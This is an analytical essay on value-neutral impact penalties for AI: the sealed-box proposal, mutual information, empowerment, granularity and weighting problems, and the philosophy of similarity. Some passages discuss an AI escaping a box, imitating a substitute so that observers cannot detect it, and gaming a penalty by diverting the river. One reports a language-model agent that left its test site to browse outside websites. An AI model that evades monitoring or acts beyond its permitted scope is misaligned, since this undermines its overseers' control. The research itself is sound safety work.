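If the press reports that the AI has started, the examiner needs only one newspaper to detect it, and even a harmless plan gets a high penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's sealed box, described in *Reduced impact AI*, is meant to prevent this by giving the AI the option of behaving as though it had never existed. The box is a private room with enough tools for the AI to leave if it chooses. After an hour, the AI's mind is overwritten and the room is shaken vigorously.

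A commenter asked what this adds to locking an AI up. Armstrong admitted that so far there was little difference between his proposal and a very well-boxed AI. Another commenter answered that greater intelligence helps an AI escape from an ordinary box, but also helps it keep its impact low if that is its goal.

Any message from the room would still reveal that the AI is on, since an empty room sends no messages. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adding a substitute that will reply if the AI fails to start, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages. A coherent message then no longer shows that the AI is on. But the AI now has a reason to imitate the substitute perfectly, so its answers are no better than the substitute's would have been.

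An AI can do some useful work without an observer noticing. Armstrong imagines an AI adding a few paperclips to a constant stream of them flowing through the room. If about 10,000 pass through, with a standard deviation of 100, three extra paperclips let the best observer detect the AI with only 50.6% accuracy. Filling the village reservoir is easier to detect, because the AI raises the probability that it is full from 0.10 to 0.90, even with the pump. One look at the reservoir has an expected ratio of 8.1, and a second independent look would raise it to about 66. To allow such work, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the AI's intended output from the test and count only other evidence of its activity.

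## Mutual information between an agent's actions and the future

We can also measure an AI's impact by how much its choices determine what happens, rather than by whether anyone could detect the AI. If the river's state depends strongly on which plan the AI picks, learning the plan makes that state easier to predict. Mutual information measures how much easier, and it doesn't require us to define a distance between outcomes.

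### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), measures how uncertain we are about it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information is the expected fall in the entropy of one variable when we learn another. For an agent's action A and a later state S′,

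I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′ | A) is the average entropy that remains once we know the action. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on these quantities, also writes it as H(A) − H(A | S′). The later state therefore tells us exactly as much about the action as the action tells us about the state.

Suppose the AI tosses a fair coin to choose between the pump and the diversion. The river runs low with probability 0.10 under one plan and 0.90 under the other, so before we see the coin the probability is 0.50 and the entropy is 1 bit. Once we know the plan, the entropy is 0.47 bits either way. The mutual information between the plan and the state of the river is therefore 0.53 bits. For the rain it is zero, because the probability of rain is 0.30 under both plans. The calculation uses only forecasts, so chaotic changes in the weather don't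 add to the total.

The same figure comes from comparing distributions. Let M be the mixture of the outcome distributions, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Then

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) KL( P(S′ | a) ‖ M ).

Mutual information is the average KL divergence from each action's outcome distribution to the mixture. For the pump, the divergence is 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.50) + 0.90 log₂(0.90/0.50) = 0.53 bits, and the diversion gives the same value by symmetry. With two equally likely actions, this average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their outcome distributions.

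The formula also shows that mutual information compares each of the agent's actions with the agent's own average behaviour, whereas the baseline in the earlier measures was a world where the AI is off.

### Why a predictable agent scores zero

An agent that always does the same thing never departs from its average behaviour. The table shows what happens as the AI becomes more likely to choose the diversion over the pump.

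| Probability of choosing the diversion | Probability that the river runs low | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The risk to the river rises with each row of the table, while the mutual information rises and then falls back to zero. If R were this quantity, an AI that always diverts the river would score 0.99 and one that always pumps would score 0.90, whatever μ is.

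Capable agents are especially likely to benefit from this loophole. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that once we know an agent's goal, its actions give no further information about outcomes if it pursues that goal deterministically. Only randomness in the agent's behaviour, such as exploration, adds any. They expect most rational agents to be close to this case, because pursuing a goal rationally tends to lead to deterministic policies.

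Pooling different situations would make the mutual information misleadingly positive, because the agent's action depends on its situation. In Belikov's example, an agent always turns left in one room and right in another. Its action shares a lot of information with the room it is in, but once we know the room, the action shares almost none with where the agent goes next.

We could replace the action with X, the event that the AI is switched on. This has a different problem, because the designers make X almost certain. The mutual information between two variables can't exceed the entropy of either one. If the AI is on with probability 0.999, the entropy of its on/off state is only 0.011 bits, so the measure can't exceed that, however large the AI's effect on the world. In the river example, the mutual information is 0.0029 bits for the diversion and 0.00002 bits for the pump. If the designers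 cut the chance that the AI is off from one in a thousand to one in a million, the value for the diversion falls to 0.000003 bits, although the AI drains the river just as often.

The designers can fix this by calculating as if X and not-X were equally likely, which leaves both forecasts unchanged. The result is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.62 bits for the diversion and 0.007 bits for the pump.

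### Measuring what the agent could do

A different repair sets aside what the agent does and considers what it could do. Its empowerment in state s is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities could produce:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and a later state, over all the ways of choosing those actions. Engineers know this maximum as channel capacity. It is roughly the number of bits the agent could send to somebody who sees only the later state. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

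Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain why the maximum matters. They imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state and one to a different state. If the agent picks its actions with equal probability, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats, so the agent appears to have almost no influence, even though it can choose between two outcomes. The mutual information is highest when the agent picks the unusual action half the time and one of the other 99 the rest of the time, which gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats (one bit).

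The gap can widen over time. In another example, an agent has two actions with different results, but many longer sequences of actions lead into a trap. Over five steps, 32 sequences are possible. If the agent chooses among them with equal probability, the mutual information is equivalent to 1.14 distinct outcomes, while the maximum over all ways of choosing is still equivalent to two.

Jung and colleagues find the best probabilities with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities and calculates the KL divergence, in nats, from each action's outcomes to the current mixture. It then multiplies each action's probability by e raised to that divergence and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Repeating these steps shifts probability towards actions with distinctive outcomes.

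In the reservoir example, the AI has three options: do nothing, pump or divert. If it chooses each with equal probability, its action carries 0.53 bits of information about the river. The algorithm maximizes this information by assigning a probability of 51% to doing nothing and 49% to diverting, which gives an empowerment of 0.62 bits. It assigns zero probability to pumping because pumping affects the river in nearly the same way as doing nothing.

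The 0.62 bits describe the AI's situation before it acts, so they are the same whether it then pumps or diverts. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this maximum "potential empowerment" and use "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that an agent's behaviour actually produces. They compare potential empowerment to climbing to a summit and staying there, with many trails available, and effective empowerment to setting off down one of those trails. An AI that always diverts the river has an effective empowerment of zero and a potential empowerment of 0.62 bits.

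Most research on empowerment tries to increase it, to motivate an agent that has no external reward. Jung and colleagues computed it for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, looking three steps ahead. Empowerment was generally higher in the centre than in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger, even though nothing in the program specified that passengers mattered, because picking someone up gives the taxi new ways to affect the world. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) relates empowerment to the energy an agent uses.

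### Empowerment as a penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested penalising empowerment instead of rewarding it, because we may want an agent to stay out of positions where it could easily cause side effects, even if it has no plan to do so. Amodei and colleagues would prefer, for example, that a cleaning robot left its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronics, whether or not it planned to mop there. A measure based on the expected state of the room might miss this risk, since the robot expects to leave the electronics dry, but empowerment increases when the robot brings the bucket in because the robot can then do more.

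"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" immediately says that the idea would not quite work as written, and gives three counterexamples. In one, an agent can press or not press a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes. Because the agent has only two options, this counts as at most one bit, the same as a switch for a desk lamp. In another, somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does. The notes are part of the future state and differ for every action, so the agent has maximum empowerment even if nobody ever reads them. With 100 available actions, that is 6.6 bits for a single step, compared with one bit for the button.

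In their remaining counterexample, an agent with this penalty might destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. The reservoir AI would have a similar reason to divert the river. Suppose the diversion is permanent, while pumping leaves the AI free to divert the river the next day. The AI still has 0.62 bits of empowerment over the river after pumping, but none after diverting it, because the river will then run low with probability 0.90 whatever the AI does. If R is the empowerment left over, the pump scores 0.90 − 0.62μ and the diversion scores 0.99. The AI therefore diverts the river for every value of μ, and a larger μ strengthens the incentive.

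*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, mentions a penalty that could apply only to the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. One version would measure the mutual information between the agent's actions and the change in information, or in "value", from the present state to a future one. Using value would require someone to specify what is valuable.

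Another possibility is to penalise the agent for losing empowerment compared with a baseline. This would at least remove the reward for smashing the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) considered this approach in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* and found that it would still miss some side effects. Their example has a conveyor belt that destroys whatever reaches its end. If an agent takes a dish of sushi off the belt and puts a vase there instead, it loses the future states with an intact vase and gains those with intact sushi. If the number of reachable states stays the same, the agent is not penalised for the loss of the vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore measure the loss of reachability state by state, so that gaining access to some states cannot cancel the loss of others.

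Another option is to reward the agent for high empowerment. The agent would then avoid irreversible damage, but it would have an incentive to stop people from making irreversible changes, such as eating sushi.

### Bits of control and size of effect

The electricity example illustrates a general problem with measuring in bits, which count distinguishable outcomes but ignore how much those outcomes differ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an extreme case while studying how much power a person keeps when a robot assists them. The robot can give the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are eight options per step, or nine bits over three steps. Alternatively, the robot can help the person reach any of their four goals, none of which they could reach with the board. This help gives only 3.70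 bits over the same three steps, so a robot that maximises the person's empowerment would give them the board instead.

When used to penalize an AI, the same arithmetic gives three steps of playing with seven indicator lights a penalty nine times as large as the one for choosing to cut off a million homes. Raising μ cannot correct this, because μ multiplies both penalties equally.

Mutual information also stays the same if we relabel the outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a person with two possible goals and a device that achieves the intended one 90% of the time. If the device is rewired so that each request produces the other result, the person never gets what they want, but the information between goals and outcomes is still 0.9 bits. A value-neutral penalty is meant to ignore whether people get what they want, but mutual information also ignores the size of an effect,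 so it does not distinguish a blackout from a desk lamp going out.

Ji and colleagues prove a result that supports treating an agent with more bits of empowerment as having more usable power. In worlds with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees a certain ability to adapt to unknown goals, provided that the goals are spread evenly in every direction. The guarantee fails if some kinds of goal are more likely than others. It also fails when states are continuous, because they show that an agent can then have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt to a new reward. Human concerns are not spread evenly over the physical states of the world, so the result gives little assurance about an AI acting among people.

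In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained a neural network to estimate effective empowerment from records of what agents did and the text they saw next. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping site and log in to the administration panel. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure is an artefact of the approximation. The estimator was given no information about passwords or the agent's task, so a similar monitor could flag an agent that gains access even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

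Other high empowerment scores did not reflect important access. On tasks set in a copy of Reddit, a Qwen model left the test site in 40% of its runs to browse outside websites, which inflated its score even though it failed its tasks. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than a larger one because they invented many invalid commands and got varied error messages in response. Like the observer's notes in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, these messages differ with each action while nothing important changes. Song and colleagues therefore recommend using empowerment alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks.

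### How far ahead to look

Empowerment also depends on the horizon, meaning how many steps ahead we look. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which empowerment alternates between two values as the horizon grows, without converging. The same happens in a hallway between two rooms if the agent must move at every step and each room leads only back to the hallway. An agent that starts in the hallway could be in either room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is one bit. After an even number it is always back in the hallway, so its empowerment is zero. Designers would therefore consider the agent powerless if they looked ten steps ahead, but not if they looked eleven steps ahead. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), objects to penalising empowerment because it is sensitive to an arbitrary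 choice of horizon.

In another example from Turner and colleagues, two situations have equal empowerment at every horizon but unequal control. In one, the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently, and in the other it can't. For example, two AIs might each control the level of a river. The first sets the level to high or low on Monday, and the level stays the same on Tuesday. The second can choose the level separately each day. If we look only at Monday or only at Tuesday, each AI has one bit of empowerment. But over both days, the second can produce four different histories, while the first can produce only two.

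Turner and colleagues suggest that the definition could be repaired by measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of states. The two AIs would then have one bit and two bits of influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a definition of this kind, but it still needs a time limit. Their board of useless switches adds three bits at every step, so over a long enough horizon it outweighs everything else in the example.

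Designers must also choose how finely to observe the states. Jung and colleagues note that if states are continuous and actions have exact, distinct results, empowerment is always at its maximum, because even the smallest difference counts as a separate outcome. To prevent this, they add a little random noise to their deterministic simulations, and the amount of noise affects the empowerment value.

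### Whether the AI's existence is an important fact

In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong uses information in another way. He reasons that if an AI has low impact, whether it exists should be less important than the rest of what we know. But if a superintelligence is about to cover the world with smiley faces, who becomes the next president makes no difference, and the AI's motivation is the most important fact anyone knows about the future.

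Suppose closing a dam upstream would raise the probability of a low river from 0.05 to 0.60. With the pump, learning that the AI is on raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.10, so the AI matters less than the dam. With the diversion, it rises to 0.90, so the AI matters more. The dam's effect provides a natural threshold, but such a threshold depends on what else is happening. In a year when an earthquake or a war could also empty the river, the diversion would no longer exceed the threshold, so an AI could do more damage in turbulent times.

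Choosing which facts to compare with X is also hard. Armstrong points out that someone who has already watched twenty trillion cat videos learns almost nothing from one more, so X would look important next to any single video. Compressing the evidence would remove this repetition, but then every remaining bit seems equally important. The name of the next president ought to matter more than the species of a plant in Armstrong's garden, but someone tracking every particle would need both facts equally. The plant disturbs the particles around it, and within eight minutes a different plant would have put the atoms in the Sun in different positions.

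Armstrong answers that a real AI can't track every particle and must use averages. If two gases are about to mix, for example, their average pressure is useful for predicting the future, but their separate pressures are not. The importance of a fact would then depend on the AI's limits. This has the same weakness as other measures that rely on limited foresight, since a more capable AI would rank the facts differently.

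Armstrong thought it might be more rewarding to look at how X changes the importance of other facts. In a world without the AI, the result of the next election matters more than the possibility that some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI wanted to take over within the year, the order would reverse. An AI penalised for such reversals could use only facts that were going to matter anyway, and only to the extent that they would have mattered. Armstrong thought a takeover under this restriction would be immensely difficult even for a superintelligence. The post gives no formula, and he admits he has no clear way to measure importance. One suggestion is to change each piece of evidence slightly and see how far the forecast moves.

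### Using many utility functions

Armstrong and Levinstein offer a more definite version. They take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which scores worlds in its own way, and a large set ℱ of facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on. The penalty is

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not-X) |.

R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the expected value of any function in the set, given any selection of the facts. For example, one function might be 1 when the river is normal and 0 when it runs low. If we condition on no facts, switching on the AI changes this function's expected value by 0.05 for the pump and 0.85 for the diversion.

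Unlike mutual information, this penalty can reflect the size of an effect. A function that counts the homes with electricity would change by a million if the AI cut off a million homes, but wouldn't change if it turned off a lamp. Someone has to decide how to scale the functions, though, because multiplying one by a thousand also multiplies its contribution to R. If the set contains every function of the chosen variables with values between 0 and 1, then R (with no further facts) is the total variation distance between the two forecasts. Functions that indicate whether the AI is on would give R = 1 for every plan, so Armstrong and Levinstein leave them out.

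One proposal is to let the AI or another superintelligence choose a class of functions, 𝒰, that probably includes everything people care about, then add others to guard against vulnerabilities nobody has thought of. The penalty treats improvements and harms alike because it uses the absolute difference. Choosing 𝒰 still takes some knowledge of human values, which value-neutral measures were meant to do without, but the designers don't have to identify the one correct function within it.

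Another difficulty is that the formula can count chaotic effects in full again, because it takes the maximum over sets of facts. In the earlier exchange about hurricanes, the sneeze barely changed the probability of a storm because a thousand other uncertain events also affected the result. But one set of facts could state how all thousand events turned out, and given that set, the sneeze determines whether the hurricane happens. Any utility function that depends on whether hurricanes happen then produces a large penalty. Restricting ℱ to coarse facts would avoid this, as would averaging over the sets of facts, weighted by their probability.

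The formula also omits the comparison that motivated it. It measures how much X matters once we know other facts, but not whether those facts matter more than X. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that one could instead measure the importance of the other facts given X, but they give no formula for this.

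## How granularity, weights and units decide which changes count

Before an AI can compute R, its designers have to decide which differences between worlds count, and by how much. Those decisions can determine which plan gets the larger penalty. Cells are the simplest case, because a change within one cell does not count.

### Merging cells

If we merge "river low" with "river normal" in the four cells made from the river and the rain, only the rain is left, and its probability is 0.30 under both plans and with the AI off. Total variation distance (TV) and KL divergence are then zero for both the pump and the diversion. Neither measure includes the damage to the river any more, so the AI diverts the river for every value of μ.

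This is an extreme case of the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let P and Q be two forecasts over fine cells, and let P′ and Q′ be the same forecasts after someone merges some of the cells. Then

TV(P′, Q′) ≤ TV(P, Q) and KL(P′‖Q′) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

The intuition is that throwing away detail can't make two forecasts easier to tell apart. Someone who sees the fine cells can always ignore the extra detail, so they can guess whether the AI was on at least as well as someone who sees only the merged cells. For TV, the proof is short. TV is the largest gap in probability over all events, and every event that the merged cells can describe is also one that the fine cells can describe. For KL, the fine divergence splits into two parts:

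KL(P‖Q) = KL(P′‖Q′) + Σ P′(c) KL(P_c‖Q_c).

The sum runs over the merged cells c, and P_c and Q_c are the forecasts for what happens inside each cell. Merging removes this sum, which is never negative, so it can't increase the measured change. The same inequality holds for random noise, which is why the faulty rain gauge in an earlier example reduced the measured change from 0.60 to 0.48.

The inequality limits each plan's penalty separately, so merging can still reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose we split "low" into "low but flowing" and "dry", with these invented forecasts:

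| | AI off | Pump | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Low but flowing | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Dry | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The diversion nearly always leaves a trickle, while the pump occasionally drains the river completely. The penalties depend on where the designers draw the lines:

| Cells | TV, pump | TV, diversion | KL, pump | KL, diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
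| Normal / low but flowing / dry | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.043 | 2.51 |
| Normal / low or dry | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.021 | 2.38 |
| Normal or low / dry | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| Everything in one cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging cells raises none of the penalties, as the theorem requires. But if the designers only distinguish a dry river from a flowing one, the pump's impact is four times the diversion's by TV and about ten times by KL. With the TV penalty, the AI then diverts the river if μ is below 89 and does nothing if μ is above 89.

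Using the finest possible cells doesn't solve this, because splitting cells never lowers TV, and once the cells are fine enough to reveal whether the AI is on, TV is 1 for every plan. With only one cell, TV is 0 for every plan. Any useful level of detail lies between these extremes, and designers can't use the measure to find it.

The largest-gap penalty of Armstrong and Levinstein doesn't obey the inequality, because adding an unaffected variable such as rain makes it smaller.

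### Units and weights

A measure that adds up changes in physical quantities has to put them on a common scale. Suppose plan A changes electricity use by 1,000 kWh and the river's flow by 1 cubic metre per second, while plan B changes them by 1 kWh and 20 cubic metres per second. We can add up the two changes in different units:

| Units | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| kWh and cubic metres per second | 1,000 + 1 = 1,001 | 1 + 20 = 21 |
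| MWh and litres per second | 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 | 0.001 + 20,000 ≈ 20,000 |

Plan A is further from the baseline in the first row and plan B is further in the second, though neither plan has changed. The order also reverses with straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares.

Units act as weights. If an extra kilowatt-hour costs w_E points and a change of one cubic metre per second costs w_F, then

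R = w_E |ΔE| + w_F |ΔF|,

and plan A has the larger impact when 999 w_E is greater than 19 w_F. The ranking therefore depends on whether a cubic metre per second counts for more or less than about 53 kWh. The units in the first row set this exchange rate at 1, and those in the second set it at a million. Someone who chose either pair because the numbers looked tidy would have decided how much a river matters compared with electricity without noticing.

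Statisticians often remove units by dividing each quantity by its standard deviation, so that a change counts in proportion to how unusual it is. The designers must still choose what to compare each change with. Suppose the river's flow has a standard deviation of 5 cubic metres per second. If electricity use is measured for the whole county, with the earlier standard deviation of 500,000 kWh, plan A scores 0.2 and plan B scores 4. If it is measured for the village, with a standard deviation of 50 kWh, plan A scores 20.2 and plan B still scores 4.

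The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale also affects which changes count as larger. Suppose one river's flow falls from 200 to 180 cubic metres per second and another's falls from 2 to 1. On a linear scale, the large river has changed 20 times as much, but on a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional change, the small one has changed over six times as much.

TV, KL and mutual information have no units, but whoever lists the variables can still affect how much each change counts, even if every variable has the same weight. Suppose R is the sum of the TV for each variable. The pump shifts the probability that the village substation overheats by 0.10 and the probability of a low river by 0.05. The diversion shifts only the probability of a low river, by 0.85. With one variable for the substation and one for the river, the pump scores 0.15 and the diversion 0.85. If an engineer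 instead lists ten temperature sensors in the substation, each with a shift of 0.10, the pump's total rises to 1.05 and it now has the larger impact.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Putting every possible property on the list to avoid this would make the list useless. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a "theorem of the ugly duckling", which implies that, if all properties count equally, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson sets out the proof and its assumptions in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

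Start with n complete descriptions, exactly one of which fits any given object. A property is any set of these descriptions, so an object has the property if its own description belongs to the set. There are 2ⁿ such sets. An object has half of these properties, or 2ⁿ⁻¹. Two objects with different descriptions share the properties whose sets contain both descriptions, and there are always 2ⁿ⁻² of those. Another 2ⁿ⁻² belong only to one object, and 2ⁿ⁻² only to the other. If similarity is the number of shared properties divided by the number that either object has, it is

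2ⁿ⁻² / (3 × 2ⁿ⁻²) = 1/3

for any two different objects.

The four cells of the reservoir example are four complete descriptions, which give 16 possible properties. A world with a normal river and no rain shares four of these with a world where the river is low and there is no rain. It also shares four with a world where the river is low and it rains. The first pair seem more alike because they share the property "dry", but the second pair share the property "the river is low exactly when it rains", which the first pair do not.

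"The river is low exactly when it rains" sounds contrived, but it does the same job as "rain" in a description of the world. Anyone who knows whether the river is low and whether this odd condition holds can work out whether it is raining. The two descriptions contain the same information and disagree about how many variables change:

| Change from a normal river and no rain | Variables: river, rain | Variables: river, "low exactly when it rains" |
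|---|---|---|
| River becomes low, still dry | 1 | 2 |
| River becomes low, rain starts | 2 | 1 |

An agent that tries to change as few variables as possible would therefore prefer different outcomes under the two descriptions.

In his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until somebody specifies in what respect, and that the word "similar" adds little once they have. At an airport, for example, an onlooker compares the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, and none of them is wrong about which bags are alike.

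Goodman also invented the property "grue" to show how odd properties can mislead us. In the version the philosopher David Lewis uses, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examined it before 2000, or if it is blue and nobody did. A similarly odd variable can reverse an impact measure's ranking of the pump and the diversion. One such variable is true if the AI is off and the river is normal, or if the AI is on and the river is low. It is true with probability 0.95 when the AI is off, 0.10 under the pump and 0.90 under the diversion, so the pump has an impact of 0.85 and the diversion 0.05.

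Armstrong and Levinstein's rule against variables tied too directly to the AI's activation excludes this variable. But they meet the same difficulty when they consider letting an AI extend a concept of low impact to new situations. The concept "if the AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts" fits every case in which the AI is off. They found no easy way to rule out such concepts in general.

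Blumson responds to the ugly duckling problem by weighting properties, so that "dry" counts for more than "low exactly when it rains". Another approach is to count only genuine properties, but this is difficult. Blumson shows that an influential theory by the metaphysician David Armstrong (a different Armstrong) allows each object only one property, so any two different objects have nothing in common. Weights avoid this problem, but philosophers disagree about what they represent. Goodman thought that they reflect how important a property is to the people making the comparison, while Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. A value-neutral impact measure needs something like Lewis's view to be right, because if the weights only record what matters to us, the measure depends on our values.

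### Lewis and the nuclear button

Lewis needed a ranking of possible worlds by similarity for his theory of "what if" statements. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) holds that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but not C. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that it seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and a small fault stops the missiles is surely much more like ours than one with a nuclear holocaust. Lewis's theory would then make the statement false.

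Lewis replied by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the button. He assumed that the actual world follows deterministic laws and called any breach of those laws a miracle.

- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, by a tiny miracle, and he presses the button. War follows.
- No miracle happens, so the whole past must have been different for Nixon to press it.
- After the tiny miracle in his brain, another one makes the signal vanish in the wire. There is no war, but his fingerprints are on the button and the click is on tape.
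- A huge miracle stops the signal and also erases the fingerprints, the recording, his memories and every other trace, so the world matches ours exactly from then on.

The statement about the holocaust is true only if the world with the war is the most similar, so Lewis ranked the kinds of similarity to make it so. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread miracles, the second is to maximise the region of space and time in which the worlds match perfectly, and the third is to avoid small miracles. Approximate similarity has "little or no importance", even in matters that concern us greatly.

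Lewis argued that we should use the "what if" statements we already accept to find the right kind of similarity, rather than choose a kind of similarity first and test the statements against it. He also accepted that a different kind of similarity applies to the statement "if Nixon had pressed the button, the world would be very different".

An impact measure needs a different kind of similarity ranking from Lewis's. His can help identify what would have happened if the AI had stayed off, but it would be a bad measure of how much the AI changed, since it puts a world with a nuclear war closer to the actual world than one with a fault in a wire. Designers could still copy his method by adjusting the weights until R agrees with their judgments about vases, rivers and hurricanes.

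A measure fitted to known cases can still be wrong about new ones, so the fitting is not in itself circular. Lewis admitted that some cases fit his theory only if approximate similarity counts for nothing, and that another seemed to fit only if it counts for something. But he was fitting his theory to judgements about what would have happened, while the designers would be fitting their measure to judgements about which changes are large enough to matter.

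### The charge that choosing variables is a value judgement

Arbital argues more generally that when we divide the world into variables, the question of which ones an AI should leave alone is "value-laden". The answer is complicated, getting a detail wrong makes it go badly wrong, and the boundaries of the concepts involved depend on what people want as well as on the facts. Yudkowsky's alternative is an AI that disturbs fewer variables of any kind. It is open to the same objection because, as in the example with the river and the rain, the number of variables disturbed depends on how somebody has described the world.

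Naiff and Goel apply the charge to using large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets. In an example they take from Stuart Armstrong, an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human is a trivial change compared with displacing that much mass. Moving the Earth by one metre, counted as mass times distance, is indeed over a million times larger than moving every person on it by 10,000 km.

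Arbital describes a similar problem in deciding which consequences of a completed task the penalty should exempt. If an AI paints cars pink, we don't want it to stop people from noticing, but we do want it to avoid using pink nanomachines that go on to copy themselves. We could specify that people noticing is fine and runaway nanomachines are bad, but then the penalty would no longer be value-neutral.

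Arbital suggests a more abstract distinction, under which the AI could treat the typical consequences of a task as allowed. For example, most ways of painting a car pink cause people to notice, whereas few cause anything to replicate. But which consequences are typical depends on how we count the ways. Replication is rare if each brand of paint is one way and all nanomachines together are another, but it may be typical if we count every possible nanomachine design separately. Typical consequences are also not always what we want. An AI shutting down a nuclear power station should try hard to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting one down release some.

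### Agreement across many metrics

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to avoid relying on any single choice when comparing the shapes of forecasts. A broader version of this approach would count a plan as low impact only if it scored as low impact under every reasonable choice of units, weights and cells.

This works when one plan is worse in every respect. A plan C that used 2,000 kWh and cut the river's flow by 25 cubic metres per second would have a larger impact than plans A and B under any positive weights. But we can't rank A against B by agreement, because their order depends on whether a cubic metre per second is weighted more heavily than 53 kWh. Adding more metrics also reduces agreement. If we allow contrived variables such as "low exactly when it rains", even simple comparisons become disputed, so the definition of "natural" has to exclude them.

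A theorem from the study of voting limits how metrics can be combined into one overall ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no general rule can turn several rankings into one while meeting a few mild conditions, unless one ranking always prevails. The conditions include following the rankings whenever they all agree, and ordering any two options without reference to a third. Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, argue that this limits theories like Lewis's, which combine several aspects of similarity into overall similarity. A designer can avoid the limit by using the sizes of the differences as well as their order. But adding sizes from different metrics requires an exchange rate between them, which is the problem the metrics were supposed to solve.

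Naiff and Goel propose a conservative way to combine different people's views. If person A measures impact by d_A and person B by d_B, the AI uses max(d_A, d_B), so an action has a high impact if anyone thinks it does. People don't have to agree on which changes are good, and nobody's concerns get averaged away. But the two scales have to be comparable, because someone who multiplied all their figures by a thousand would set the maximum in nearly every case. With millions of people, somebody will probably rate the pump as high-impact.

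### Variables that physics singles out

Another reply is that the way the world works makes some descriptions more useful for prediction than others. In *Chaos Induces Abstractions* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that chaos destroys most information about a system's details and leaves a few summaries that still predict its future. In a sealed container of gas, collisions soon make the starting positions of the molecules useless for prediction. The total energy does not change, so we can still use it, along with the volume and the amount of gas, to work out the temperature and pressure much later. Anyone who wanted to predict the gas would end up using these variables, whatever their goals.

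The data-processing inequality can make this precise. Let S₀ be the detailed state now, S_t the state at a later time t, and f(S₀) a summary of the present state. If

P(S_t | S₀) = P(S_t | f(S₀)),

then the summary contains everything in the present state that helps to predict the later one. Two present states with the same summary lead to the same forecast, so designers can merge them into one cell without losing any information about the AI's effects at time t. Real summaries satisfy this only approximately, but the approximation is something we can test without asking what anyone values.

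The choice of t still matters. The position of each storm is a useful summary for predicting tomorrow's weather, but almost nothing about today's storms helps predict the weather next year. A designer who looks only at what remains predictable after a century would ignore a hurricane that kills thousands of people this week.

Predictability is also a poor guide to importance. The orbits of the planets are among the most predictable things known, so this approach would give them a prominent place, as in the example of the unbalanced Earth. But burning the only copy of a book in a sealed room leaves the room's total energy unchanged, so a measure of total energy would miss the loss. Blumson makes a related objection to identifying natural properties with those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, because ordinary objects do not usually resemble one another in those respects.

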